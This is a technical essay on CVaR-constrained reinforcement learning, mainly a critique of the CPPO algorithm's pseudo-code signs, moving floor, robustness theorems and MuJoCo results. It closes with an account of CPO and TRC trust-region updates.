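1. Run the current policy for $N$ episodes.
2. Compute the return $D_i$ of each episode $i$ and estimate the advantage of every action taken.
3. Move the cutoff η towards VaR.
4. Update the policy.
5. Adjust λ to the violation or slack.
6. Train the value network.
7. Reset β, using the returns just collected.

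PPO enters at step 4. The Lagrangian gradient weights the actions of an episode by its return minus a penalty, $D-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(\eta-D)^+$. CPPO splits this in two and treats the halves differently. With $T$ steps per episode and a step size $\ell$, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\ell\Big[\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i,t}\nabla_\theta\min\big(w_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_{i,t}\big)\;-\;\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(\eta-D_i)^+\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\Big]$$

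The first term comes from PPO, which uses a separate advantage for each action and clips each probability ratio. The second term is the CVaR penalty in its 2014 form, which applies one weight to the whole episode without clipping.

In the earlier update on the ten returns, the worst episode had a penalty of 150, which CPPO applies to every action in that episode. If the hopper landed well 30 times and then made one bad landing and fell, the penalty makes all 31 landings less likely. The PPO term treats the landings differently, because the bad one has a negative advantage and the good ones do not. Harmless actions vary at random from one episode to the next, so the penalty on them averages out only over very many bad episodes, not over one or two.

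The PPO term is also averaged over $NT$ steps and the penalty over $N$ episodes, although the Lagrangian would divide both by $N$. With $T$ = 1,000, an action with advantage −20 in the worst of the ten episodes has a weight of 20/10,000 = 0.002 in the PPO term and 150/10 = 15 in the penalty. This need not change where training settles, because λ can adapt until the two terms balance, at a value a thousand times smaller than in the Lagrangian. But a given change in λ then has a thousand times the effect, so λ needs a much smaller step size to avoid the overshoot that Lagrangian methods are prone to.

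### What the missing clip does

At the start of an update every probability ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect on the first gradient step and matters only because PPO takes several steps on the same data. CPPO's code builds on Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching codebase. The PPO version there takes up to 80 policy steps per batch by default, as documented in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*. CPPO's published pseudo-code has a single line for the policy update, which presumably stands for several such steps.

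Repeating the penalty step is risky because the penalty pushes harder the further the policy has already moved. A policy for continuous control usually draws each torque from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the network. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 and a torque in a bad episode was 0.5 above the mean. The gradient of its log-probability with respect to the mean is the distance divided by the variance, 0.5/0.25 = 2, and the penalty pushes the mean away from that torque in proportion to this gradient. Once the mean has moved another 0.5 away, the distance is 1 and the gradient is 4.

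By then the KL divergence in that state is 0.5, fifty times TRPO's limit. If the penalty used the probability ratio, as PPO's objective does, the gradient would be multiplied by $w$, which has dropped to 0.22, and the push would have fallen from 2 to 0.9. Clipping the ratio at 0.8 as well would have stopped the push after the mean had moved by about 0.1.

Early stopping and the choice of optimiser limit the damage in practice. Many PPO implementations end the update when the KL divergence gets too large, although the penalty may push the divergence to that limit before the PPO term has had much effect. Ying and colleagues also trained everything with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. This limits the length of a step, but a large penalty still determines its direction. Adam's running estimate of gradient size also stays high for a while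 after one disastrous episode, which makes the following steps smaller.

CVaR methods can keep PPO's clip. The unconstrained CVaR-PPO baseline in *Return Capping* (2025) maximises CVaR by running the ordinary clipped update on only the worst fraction α of episodes. The paper reports that this works better than the standard CVaR policy gradient in some environments. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based* (2025) later moved the penalty inside the clip in a CVaR-constrained PPO for a four-legged robot.

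### Small tail fractions

A smaller α makes the penalty noisier, because fewer episodes contribute to it and each has more weight. The following table is for batches of 20 episodes with the cutoff at the true VaR. The third column is λ/(αN), the weight of one unit of shortfall in the batch average.

| Tail fraction α | Tail episodes per batch, on average | Weight per unit of shortfall | Batches with no tail episode |
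|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.25λ | 1% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.5λ | 12% |
| 0.05 | 1 | λ | 36% |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5λ | 82% |

At α = 0.05, the policy gets no penalty in about a third of the epochs, and one or two episodes determine the penalty in the rest. If shortfalls are similarly spread out at both values of α, an equally accurate gradient takes four times as many episodes at 0.05 as at 0.2. *Return Capping* likewise criticises CVaR policy gradients in general for very poor sample efficiency, especially at low α.

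Batches with no returns below the cutoff also distort the updates to the multiplier λ. The CVaR estimate then equals the cutoff, which is higher than the true CVaR, so a policy exactly at the CVaR floor appears to be above it and λ falls. When a later batch includes a return below the cutoff, λ jumps.

With Spinning Up's defaults, an epoch has 4,000 steps and an episode up to 1,000, so a batch contains only four episodes if the hopper stays upright. The worst 20% of four episodes is less than one episode. Ying and colleagues may have used much larger batches, but their paper does not give $N$, α, the step sizes or the upper limit on λ. A replication would have to start from the code, which Ying links to in *Publications*.

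### Sign errors in the published algorithm

The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix differs from the update above in one sign. It correctly subtracts the gradient of the penalty from θ, but it also subtracts the gradient of the clipped objective, which stands in for $J$. Because the Lagrangian contains $-J$, a step that lowers the Lagrangian must raise $J$, so the gradient of the clipped objective should be added, as it is above and in the paper's own derivation.

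Implemented as printed, the line would make good actions less likely and bad ones more likely. Clipping would not prevent this, because it does not limit policy changes that go against the advantage. CPPO's reported returns are higher than ordinary PPO's, so the experiments almost certainly did not use the printed sign.

The line for the value network has the same kind of mistake and would increase the network's prediction error. The line for λ has no step to keep λ from going below 0, although the optimisation problem in the main text requires λ ≥ 0. A negative λ would turn the penalty into a bonus for bad episodes.

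The confusion has carried over into later work. *FinRL-DeepSeek* (Benhenda, 2025) applies CPPO to stock trading and writes the loss as the PPO objective *plus* λ times the violation. Maximising that sum rewards violations, and minimising it makes the policy worse at earning reward. The paper also gives α as 0.05 for the worst 5%, but keeps the original factor 1/(1 − α), under which 0.05 means the worst 95%. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which predates CPPO, subtracts the constraint term from the clipped objective, the right sign for an objective to be maximised.

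### A floor that moves with the policy

The pseudo-code lists β as an input but uses the user's value only in the first epoch. In each later epoch, β is the mean of the worst $K$ of the $N$ returns from the previous epoch. Ying and colleagues choose $K/N$ larger than the tail fraction in the constraint to reduce risk.

Suppose the constraint applies to the worst 20% of the ten returns and β is the mean of the worst 30%. The three worst returns are −40, 20 and 70, so β = 50/3 ≈ 16.7. The CVaR is the mean of the two worst, −10. The policy therefore violates the constraint by 26.7, measured against a floor computed from the same returns.

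The mean of the worst 30% of returns is never below the mean of the worst 20%, and the two are equal only if all the returns in the larger tail are the same. So unless the policy improves enough from one epoch to the next, or gets a lucky batch, it violates the constraint and λ rises. The floor also rises as the policy's worst returns improve. For example, if the two worst returns improve to 14 and 20, CVaR rises to 17, which is above the old floor of 16.7, but the new floor is (14 + 20 + 70)/3 = 34.7.

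If the multiplier λ keeps rising, the mean return counts less and less, and in the limit the algorithm maximises only CVaR. The three policies from the comparison of constraining with maximising illustrate this: *fast* (the ten returns, with mean 66.6), *moderate* (mean 57, worst three returns 0, 10 and 70) and *steady* (always 30).

Suppose that in each epoch the algorithm runs whichever policy has the highest $J+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}$, that every batch matches the policy's distribution exactly, and that the step size for λ is 0.01. The moderate policy scores higher than the fast one once λ exceeds 0.64, and the steady policy scores higher than the moderate one once λ exceeds 1.08.

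| Epoch | λ | Policy | CVaR | Floor from previous epoch | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | fast | −10 | 16.7 | +0.27 |
| 2 | 0.77 | moderate | 5 | 16.7 | +0.12 |
| 3 | 0.88 | moderate | 5 | 26.7 | +0.22 |
| 4 | 1.10 | steady | 30 | 26.7 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 1.07 | moderate | 5 | 30 | +0.25 |
| 6 | 1.32 | steady | 30 | 26.7 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 1.28 | steady | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Training ends at the steady policy, the only one of the three whose tail returns are all equal. With a fixed floor of 0, the same procedure would soon settle into a cycle of one epoch with the fast policy and two with the moderate one. λ would never exceed 0.7, and the average return would be about 60 instead of 30. Real training stops after a limited number of epochs, and how far it moves towards pure CVaR maximisation depends on the step size for λ, which the paper does not give.

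Ying and colleagues justify the moving floor by saying that a fixed β is unreasonable while the policy keeps improving. The hopper's return grows from almost nothing to thousands during training. With a fixed floor of 2,000, λ would increase while the hopper was still learning to stand, and the penalty might be enormous by the time it could hop. With a fixed floor of 50, the constraint would soon have no effect. A floor taken from recent returns adjusts to their scale, so nobody has to guess in advance what tail return is good for a new robot.

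The price is that the constraint no longer says anything about how bad the worst outcomes may be. If something took 100 off every return, the violation would jump for one epoch, and then the floor would drop by 100 as well and the violation would be back at 26.7. A policy whose worst episodes are catastrophic satisfies the constraint if they are all equally catastrophic. With the returns unchanged between epochs, the violation is

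$$\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{K/N}\Big)\big(\text{mean of the returns between the two tails}-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big)$$

which in the example is ⅓ × (70 − (−10)) = 26.7. It measures the unevenness of the bad episodes, and their level drops out.

Because CPPO's floor moves during training, a user can't require the worst tenth of episodes to average at least 1,000, or check afterwards whether the constraint held against a fixed number. Two training runs on the same task also have different floors. The 2014 convergence theorem doesn't carry over, because it assumes that the threshold stays fixed while λ slowly adjusts to it. It also requires finitely many states. The moving floor works more like a bonus for consistent results than a safety limit. A floor that rose with the policy up to a preset value and then stopped would avoid the trouble early in training and still leave a definite requirement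 at the end.

### The lower bound on the constrained policy's return

A constraint can only lower the best achievable mean return, and Theorem 4 of the CPPO paper limits the loss. Let $\pi_s$ be the best policy without the constraint, $\pi_c$ the best policy that meets the floor, and $M$ a number that no episode's return can exceed. With α as the tail fraction,

$$J(\pi_c)\ \ge\ \frac{J(\pi_s)-(1-\alpha)M}{\alpha}$$

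The proof has two cases. In the first, $\pi_s$ already meets the floor, so the constraint has no effect and $\pi_c=\pi_s$. The bound then holds because $M$ is at least $J(\pi_s)$.

If $\pi_s$ misses the floor, the mean over its worst fraction α is below β, and the rest of its episodes return at most $M$, so

$$J(\pi_s)\le\alpha\beta+(1-\alpha)M$$

Solving for β shows that β is at least the right-hand side of the theorem. The constrained policy meets the floor, so its CVaR is at least β, and its mean is at least its CVaR. Hence $J(\pi_c)\ge\beta$, and the theorem follows. (The printed proof uses α for the tail fraction in one half and for its complement in the other, but the result survives.)

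With $J(\pi_s)=100$, $M=120$ and α = 0.1, the bound is (100 − 108)/0.1 = −80. A policy that could earn 100 on average is thus guaranteed to earn at least −80 under the constraint, which is hardly reassuring. The reason is easier to see if the bound is written as

$$M-\frac{M-J(\pi_s)}{\alpha}$$

The distance between the best conceivable return and the mean, here 20, gets multiplied by 1/α, here 10. For $J(\pi_s)=100$:

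| Highest possible return M | Bound at α = 0.1 | Bound at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 91 | 99 |
| 120 | −80 | 80 |
| 200 | −800 | 0 |

The bound is informative only if the unconstrained policy already earns close to the maximum on average or if the tail fraction is large. CVaR constraints are most useful in the opposite situation, when α is small and the policy's returns vary a lot. For the ten returns, even if $M$ has its lowest possible value of 100, the bound at α = 0.2 is 100 − 33.4/0.2 = −67. This guarantees only that the *mean* return is at least −67, which is lower than the return of the unconstrained policy's worst episode.

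The proof contains a better bound than the theorem. Whenever the constraint makes a difference, $J(\pi_c)$ is at least β, which the user knows and which is never below the theorem's bound. The theorem's only advantage is that its bound holds for every floor that some policy can meet, so the user can bound the return lost to the constraint before choosing β. The theorem applies to the exact solution of the constrained problem, not to the policy that CPPO's updates reach.

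## CPPO against ordinary PPO on five MuJoCo tasks

Ying and colleagues wanted CPPO to avoid bad episodes in the training simulator and also to keep a policy's return from collapsing if it later controls a heavier robot or one with noisy sensors. They argue that a CVaR constraint limits this loss, and they tested CPPO on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, the physics simulator also used for the hopper. CPPO had a higher mean return than ordinary PPO on all five, but only one of the differences is clearly larger than chance would explain. Their theoretical argument that the constraint makes a policy robust also has a gap.

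### How much a disturbance can cost

The argument starts from the *value function range*, the value of the best state minus the value of the worst:

$$\hat V_\pi=\max_s V(s)-\min_s V(s)$$

If a change in the environment sends the robot to a different next state than before, the most it can lose at that step is this range. Theorem 1 adds up such losses over an episode. Let $\Delta_P$ be the largest total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the next state, over all states and actions. Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it is 0 when they agree and 1 when they do not overlap. Then

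$$\big|J_{\text{new}}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta_P\,\hat V_\pi$$

(The printed theorem has 2γ in place of γ, but its proof gives the tighter version.)

Theorem 2 deals with corrupted observations. The environment stays the same, but the policy reacts to a false state and so chooses its actions from the wrong distribution. With $\Delta_\pi$ for the largest total variation distance between the right and wrong action distributions, and $r_{\max}$ for the largest reward in absolute size,

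$$\big|J_{\text{corrupted}}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta_\pi\,\hat V_\pi+\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta_\pi\,r_{\max}$$

The extra term appears because a wrong action also changes the reward at that step. Both bounds shrink with the range, so Ying and colleagues conclude that a smaller range protects a policy against both kinds of disturbance, which earlier work had treated separately.

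The hopper shows how loose these bounds are. If its reward is about 3 per step and γ = 0.99, an upright state has a value of about 300 and a state just before a fall has a value near zero, so the range is at least about 300. With $\Delta_P=0.01$, the first bound is 99 × 0.01 × 300 = 297. A disturbance that redirects one transition in a hundred could therefore eliminate nearly all of the return, which is plausible because one push at the wrong moment can knock a hopper over.

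For a change of mass, though, the bound is useless. MuJoCo computes the next state deterministically from the current state and the torques, so any change in mass shifts the next state slightly, the old and new distributions do not overlap, and $\Delta_P$ is 1. The bound is then 99 times the range, whether the robot gains a gram or doubles in weight. Ying and colleagues found that returns fell further the more they changed the mass, and they read this as agreement with Theorem 1, but in these tasks the bound does not depend on the size of the change.

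Observation noise fits the theory better because the policy draws its torques at random, so the distributions do overlap. But if noise moves the mean of a single torque by 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, $\Delta_\pi$ is already 0.08. The first term of the bound is then about eight times the range, far more than the hopper's return could fall.

### From the range to the CVaR of returns

CPPO constrains the CVaR of returns and not the range. Ying and colleagues get from one to the other in three steps:

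1. Narrow the range by raising the value of the worst state, since lowering the value of the best one would work against the aim of high returns.
2. Replace the worst state's value with the CVaR of $V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the random starting state, because methods that focus on the worst state tend to be too pessimistic.
3. Replace that with the CVaR of the return, because the return of an episode is known exactly and the value of a state is not.

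Theorem 3 justifies the last step:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(D)\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V(s_0)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the mean return of the fraction α of episodes that begin in the least valuable starting states. The left-hand side is the mean return of the fraction α of episodes with the lowest returns, so it cannot exceed the right-hand side. A floor on the CVaR of returns is therefore also a floor on the CVaR of starting values.

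The problem is in the second step. Theorems 1 and 2 involve the worst of *all* states, while Theorem 3 involves only starting states. The worst state's value and the CVaR of returns are both at most $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(V(s_0))$, but this doesn't establish how they compare with each other, so a lower bound on one doesn't imply a lower bound on the other.

A policy can satisfy the CVaR constraint by a growing margin while the range of its state values, which the constraint was meant to control, gets wider. The hopper starts every episode nearly upright. If a policy returns exactly 300 every time, its CVaR is 300 at any α. But a fall is unavoidable from some postures, and their value is close to 0 under any policy, so the range is about 300. If training then improves the gait until every episode returns 400, both CVaR and the range rise by 100.

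Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a better reason to expect some robustness from CVaR. It comes from another way of writing CVaR, known as the dual form:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(D)=\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi D]\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le\xi\le\frac1\alpha,\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1$$

Here ξ is a weight that makes some episodes more likely and others less. CVaR is the lowest mean return under any reweighting that makes no episode more than 1/α times as likely. For the ten returns at α = 0.2, the worst reweighting gives the episodes with returns of 20 and −40 a weight of 5 and the rest 0, so the mean is (5 × 20 − 5 × 40)/10 = −10, the same CVaR as before. A policy that has a CVaR of at least β therefore keeps a mean return of at least β under every disturbance of this kind, and this bound does not require the value function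 range.

The guarantee holds only for a narrow range of disturbances. A disturbance can make an episode at most 1/α times as likely, and this limit applies to the whole episode rather than to each step. If a disturbance makes every step of some bad episode 1% more likely, the episode becomes more than 5 times as likely after 162 steps, and hopper episodes last up to 1,000. The guarantee doesn't cover a change of mass, because a heavier hopper passes through sequences of states that had probability zero before, and no finite weight can produce them. Experiments are needed to show whether CPPO helps in such cases.

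### Returns after training

The five robots are a hopper, a two-legged walker (Walker2d), a half-cheetah, a four-legged ant and a three-link swimmer. Ying and colleagues trained ten policies with different random seeds for each algorithm and task. Besides PPO, the baselines were TRPO, VPG (a plain policy gradient with no limit on the size of each policy update) and PG-CMDP, their deep-network version of the 2014 Lagrangian method. CPPO and the baselines all use the Spinning Up codebase.

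The table gives the mean return and standard deviation for PPO and CPPO. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the difference in mean return divided by its standard error.

| Task | PPO | CPPO | Difference | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3372.2 ± 301.4 | 3514.7 ± 247.2 | +142.5 (4%) | 1.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 3245.4 ± 947.3 | 3680.5 ± 1121.3 | +435.1 (13%) | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 2946.3 ± 944.3 | 3194.0 ± 648.2 | +247.7 (8%) | 0.7 |
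| Swimmer | 122.0 ± 7.9 | 182.5 ± 46.0 | +60.5 (50%) | 4.1 |
| Hopper | 2726.0 ± 886.0 | 3144.6 ± 158.4 | +418.6 (15%) | 1.5 |

If the standard deviations describe the spread over the ten seeds, the standard error of the difference on Swimmer is $\sqrt{(46.0^2+7.9^2)/10}=14.8$, so the difference of 60.5 is 4.1 standard errors. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) discusses which tests suit such data. Welch's t-test fits here because it allows the two algorithms to have different spreads. With these numbers, a difference must reach 2.1 to 2.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. The difference on Swimmer is well above that threshold, with a p-value of about 0.002, and the differences on the other four tasks are well below it.

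This doesn't show that the other gains are zero. They range from 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, measured against the typical spread between seeds. Colas and colleagues found that detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations with 80% probability takes more than 50 seeds, so ten seeds were unlikely to be enough. All four differences favour CPPO, and when pooled they are about two standard errors from zero. That would be mildly persuasive if the two algorithms had been compared on equal terms, but CPPO has several more settings than PPO, and a little tuning on these same tasks could produce four small gains.

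It is also unclear whether the numbers are final returns, as stated in the paper's text, or returns of the "best policy", as stated in the table's caption. If "best policy" means the best point in each training run, the comparison favours the algorithm whose returns fluctuate more.

### The swimmer's local optimum

CPPO's one clear gain over PPO is on Swimmer, a task with a known defect. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (Franceschetti, Lacoux et al., 2022) traces reinforcement learning's poor results on the task, where simple random search scored above 300, to the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 1,000-step episode counts for about 0.00004 of a reward at the start. The best policy is then to throw the tail forward for a burst of speed and nearly stop, which earns more discounted reward than steady snake-like swimming. Policies trained this way plateau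 below about 120 in the undiscounted score that papers report. With γ = 0.9999, four standard algorithms, including TRPO, passed 300.

OpenAI's Spinning Up sets γ = 0.99 by default for PPO, and PPO's score of 122, with a spread of only 7.9, looks very much like the plateau seen with that setting. CPPO's score of 182.5, with a spread of 46, suggests that at least some of its runs found a better policy. But changing γ in the baseline would probably have raised PPO's score three times as much as switching to CPPO did.

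If the discounted objective does favour the tail throw, a policy with a higher undiscounted score may be worse at the objective it was trained on. The penalty could produce such a policy if the code computes the penalty from undiscounted episode totals, because late rewards would then count in full. This is only a guess, since the paper defines the return with discounting, but someone with the code could check it quickly.

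### Can a constraint raise the mean?

Ying and colleagues attribute CPPO's lead over PPO to its penalty on low-return episodes, which they say can also raise the mean. This can't be true of the optimal policies, because a constraint cannot raise the best achievable mean. Any real gain must arise during training, with PPO stopping short of that best mean and the penalty helping CPPO get closer to it.

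CPPO could well achieve a higher mean return than ordinary PPO. OpenAI's documentation warns that PPO's policy becomes less random during training and may get trapped in a local optimum. On the hopper, low returns mostly come from early falls, so CPPO's extra weight on bad episodes favours policies that fall less often, which also raises the mean return.

The spread of the Hopper results fits this explanation. PPO's standard deviation over seeds is 886 and CPPO's is 158. Two failed runs could explain the whole difference. Eight runs at 3,150 and two stuck at 1,000 have a mean of 2,720 and a standard deviation of 860, almost exactly PPO's figures. On this reading, fewer CPPO runs fail, but the successful ones find no better a gait than PPO's do. The pattern does not hold on every task, since CPPO's spread is larger than PPO's on HalfCheetah and Swimmer.

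PG-CMDP is roughly VPG with a CVaR constraint, so comparing the other two baselines partly tests whether penalising bad episodes generally raises the mean. If it does, PG-CMDP should beat VPG.

| Task | VPG | PG-CMDP | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 12.8 ± 0.0 | 7.4 ± 3.6 | −4.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 896.9 ± 531.1 | 928.7 ± 562.9 | 0.1 |
| Walker2d | 628.6 ± 229.4 | 596.7 ± 219.9 | −0.3 |
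| Swimmer | 48.3 ± 11.3 | 55.4 ± 18.8 | 1.0 |
| Hopper | 888.4 ± 209.5 | 1039.2 ± 21.1 | 2.3 |

It does so only on the hopper, and only just. (The difference on Ant is large relative to the standard errors but trivial in practice, as neither algorithm learned to walk.) The hopper is the one task where the constraint seems to raise the mean and reduce the spread between seeds with both kinds of policy gradient. A mistake also ends the episode on the hopper. On the half-cheetah, where falling doesn't end the episode, the constraint made almost no difference to the plain policy gradient.

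CPPO's lead might also come from its unclipped penalty, because larger steps alone might free a stuck policy. Applying the same penalty to randomly chosen episodes would separate this effect from that of risk aversion, but Ying and colleagues did not run this test.

### Changed masses and noisy observations

The robustness tests took the trained policies and disturbed them in three ways, without further training:

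- **Body mass.** The mass moved up and down from its default, for example 3.53 for the hopper and 6.36 for the half-cheetah.
- **Random noise.** Gaussian noise of increasing size distorted the observations.
- **Adversarial noise.** At each time step, a one-step gradient method shifted the observation by a small amount in a direction chosen to do harm.

Ying and colleagues plot mean return against the size of the disturbance. Every algorithm's return fell as the mass moved away from its default. They report that CPPO did better than the baselines, especially on Swimmer and Hopper under changed mass and random noise, and on Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah under adversarial noise.

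These are also the three tasks where CPPO had the largest percentage lead over PPO without any disturbance. Robustness concerns how much of its own undisturbed return a policy keeps, so a policy that starts 15% ahead may stay ahead of one that is equally robust. If CPPO fell from 3,145 to 2,500 and PPO from 2,726 to 2,400, CPPO would still have the higher curve despite losing a larger share of its return. The paper's discussion doesn't separate robustness from the initial lead.

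VPG and PG-CMDP had nearly flat curves, and Ying and colleagues describe them as robust because their value function range is low. But the range is low because they learned so little. An ant that earns a return of about 10, when PPO's earns 3,372, can lose very little when its mass changes. A policy that does equally badly from every state has a range of zero and satisfies Theorem 1 perfectly, so a small range is useful only if the policy also earns a good return.

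The experiments leave out the most direct test of CPPO. They report only mean returns, not the CVaR that the trained policies achieved or how often they met the constraint during training. The standard deviations measure variation between training runs, not between episodes of one policy, so ten policies could all have a mean return near 3,145 and each still do badly in one episode out of twenty. Running each trained policy for a few hundred episodes and averaging the worst tenth of the returns would have shown whether CPPO's lower tail is better than PPO's. A count of violations would be less informative because the floor moves, but the final CVaR could be compared across algorithms.

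### An independent retest

Foffano and colleagues later ran CPPO's public code as a baseline for their own method. They trained for 1.5 million steps with five runs per task, and used the PPO implementation from Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library. The ranges here are standard errors, not standard deviations.

| Task | PPO | CPPO | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2999 ± 432 | 2596 ± 298 | −0.8 |
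| HalfCheetah | 2408 ± 546 | 2173 ± 423 | −0.3 |
| Walker2d | 1894 ± 349 | 2164 ± 511 | 0.4 |

CPPO no longer leads on two of the three tasks, and all the differences are well within noise. Five runs are too few to rule out a gain as large as the one Ying and colleagues reported, and the two algorithms came from different codebases, which can affect results as much as the algorithms themselves. Still, these results give users of the two programs no reason to expect higher returns from CPPO. Foffano and colleagues also varied mass, friction and gravity, and found PPO and TRPO "surprisingly stable" without a risk constraint. They attribute this to the library's careful tuning, which suggests that some of the fragility in earlier comparisons came from weak baselines.

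The original 2022 results come from a floor that adjusts to the policy. In Tangri and Calliess's 2026 tests, which used a fixed limit on costs, CPPO earned far less reward than PPO on two of three tasks and stayed within the permitted violation rate in fewer than half of its training runs on each.

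## CPO, TRC and CVaR-CPO: the constraint inside a trust-region step

CPPO enforces its constraint with a penalty whose weight depends on violations in earlier epochs. CPO, the method of *Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead applies the constraint in every update by searching the trust region for the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. CPO limits expected cost, while two later methods, TRC and CVaR-CPO, use a similar step to limit CVaR.

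### The CPO update

Let $x$ be the change in the policy's parameters. The return and cost of a new policy are unknown until it runs, so CPO works with estimates from the current policy's episodes and solves

$$\max_x\ g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^\top Hx\le\delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the mean return, $b$ is the gradient of the expected cost, and $c$ is the current expected cost minus the limit $d$, so $c$ is negative when the expected cost is below the limit. The matrix $H$ describes how fast the KL divergence grows in each direction.

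These approximations are accurate only for small steps. A line search therefore shortens the step until the sampled estimates of cost and KL divergence are within their limits. If no point in the trust region meets the cost limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as much as the region allows.

Suppose the policy has only two parameters: the hopper's forward lean, which raises reward and cost equally, and the smoothness of its push-off, which raises only reward. Then $g=(1,1)$ and $b=(1,0)$. Let $H$ be the identity matrix and the trust region a circle of radius 1.

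| Starting point | Step | Multiplier λ | Predicted change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack of 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | +1.41 |
| Slack of 0.2 | (0.20, 0.98) | 0.80 | +1.18 |
| Violation of 0.5 | (−0.50, 0.87) | 1.58 | +0.37 |
| Violation of 0.9 | (−0.90, 0.44) | 3.06 | −0.46 |
| Violation of 1.2 | (−1, 0), recovery | none | −1 |

With a slack of 1, the constraint has no effect and the step follows the reward gradient. With a slack of 0.2, the lean can grow by only 0.2, and the rest of the step goes to the push-off. At a violation of 0.5, CPO reduces the lean just enough to end the violation and still gains some reward through the push-off. At a violation of 0.9, the reward falls. A violation of 1.2 is too large to remove in one update, so the recovery step leaves a predicted violation of 0.2, which the next update can remove.

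With neural networks, approximation errors often make the update infeasible, and each recovery step uses a batch of episodes without optimising the return.

### A new multiplier for every update

CPO's step points in the direction $H^{-1}(g-\lambda b)$ and, before the line search, reaches the edge of the trust region. This is a Lagrangian update, but CPO calculates λ from scratch at each step, as the value that makes the predicted cost meet the limit. In the example, λ is 0 when the cost is well below the limit and 1.58 when the cost exceeds it by 0.5.

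A multiplier λ carried over between updates has to reach the required value gradually. If λ starts at 0 and the policy's violation is 0.5, the next policy step is (0.71, 0.71), which increases the violation to 1.21. With a multiplier step size of 0.01, λ rises only to 0.005.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* tests this difference in isolation, comparing two versions with the same trust region, line search and data that differ only in how they set λ. A point-mass, a four-legged ant and a simple humanoid earned reward for running in a wide circle, while the constraint required them to stay inside a narrower strip. The point-mass and the ant also had a second task, collecting apples among bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit in every task and kept it there. With the carried-over multiplier, the policy was usually safe by the end of training, but not throughout. In the ant's circle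 task, this method looked adequate until the ant learned to run, at around update 350, and then the cost rose sharply. A starting value of λ = 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could greatly reduce the return.

A fixed penalty did no better. In the ant's circle task, policies trained with a penalty weight of 1 had very high costs, and those trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn reward.

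In most of these tasks, CPO constrained the raw cost plus a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, which gave it a safety margin and an earlier warning. Without the estimate, CPO slightly exceeded the limit.

### What the violation bound is worth

CPO comes with a guarantee for each update. If the exact surrogate problem has a solution, the new policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_C$$

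where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of $\epsilon_C$ is 0.1400/0.0001, or about 1,400. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which makes it about 5,600, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10.

If a time step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 under any policy. With a limit of 25 and γ = 0.99, the bound is below this maximum only if $\epsilon_C$ is below 75/1,400, or about 0.05. A single state in which the new policy tends to make a mistake, at an expected cost of 1, raises the bound to 1,425. Reducing the excess over the limit to 1 in that case would require a δ about two million times smaller.

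The guarantee still has some theoretical value. The excess goes to 0 as the trust region shrinks. The bound also starts from the limit $d$ rather than the previous policy's cost, so small violations can't add up from one feasible update to the next. And it depends on the *average* KL divergence, which trust-region methods control, whereas the 2015 bound for TRPO used the largest divergence in any state.

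CPO's theoretical guarantee is a very weak safety certificate. Tangri and Calliess point out that it doesn't account for errors in estimating costs and advantages from sampled episodes. It also doesn't cover recovery steps, which happen when the policy is least safe. The evidence that CPO keeps costs near the limit comes from experiments.

### TRC: CVaR from a mean and a standard deviation

Expected cost fits into CPO's step because the average cost advantage of the policy's actions predicts the effect of an update. CVaR has no such simple form. *TRC* (trust region conditional value at risk; Kim and Oh, 2022) addresses this by assuming that the episode cost follows a normal distribution.

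For a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation σ,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=m+k\sigma,\qquad k=\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the standard normal quantile and $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve there. At α = 0.1 the quantile is −1.28, the height is 0.1755 and $k$ is 1.755. A policy with a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 10 then has a CVaR of 20 + 17.55 = 37.55.

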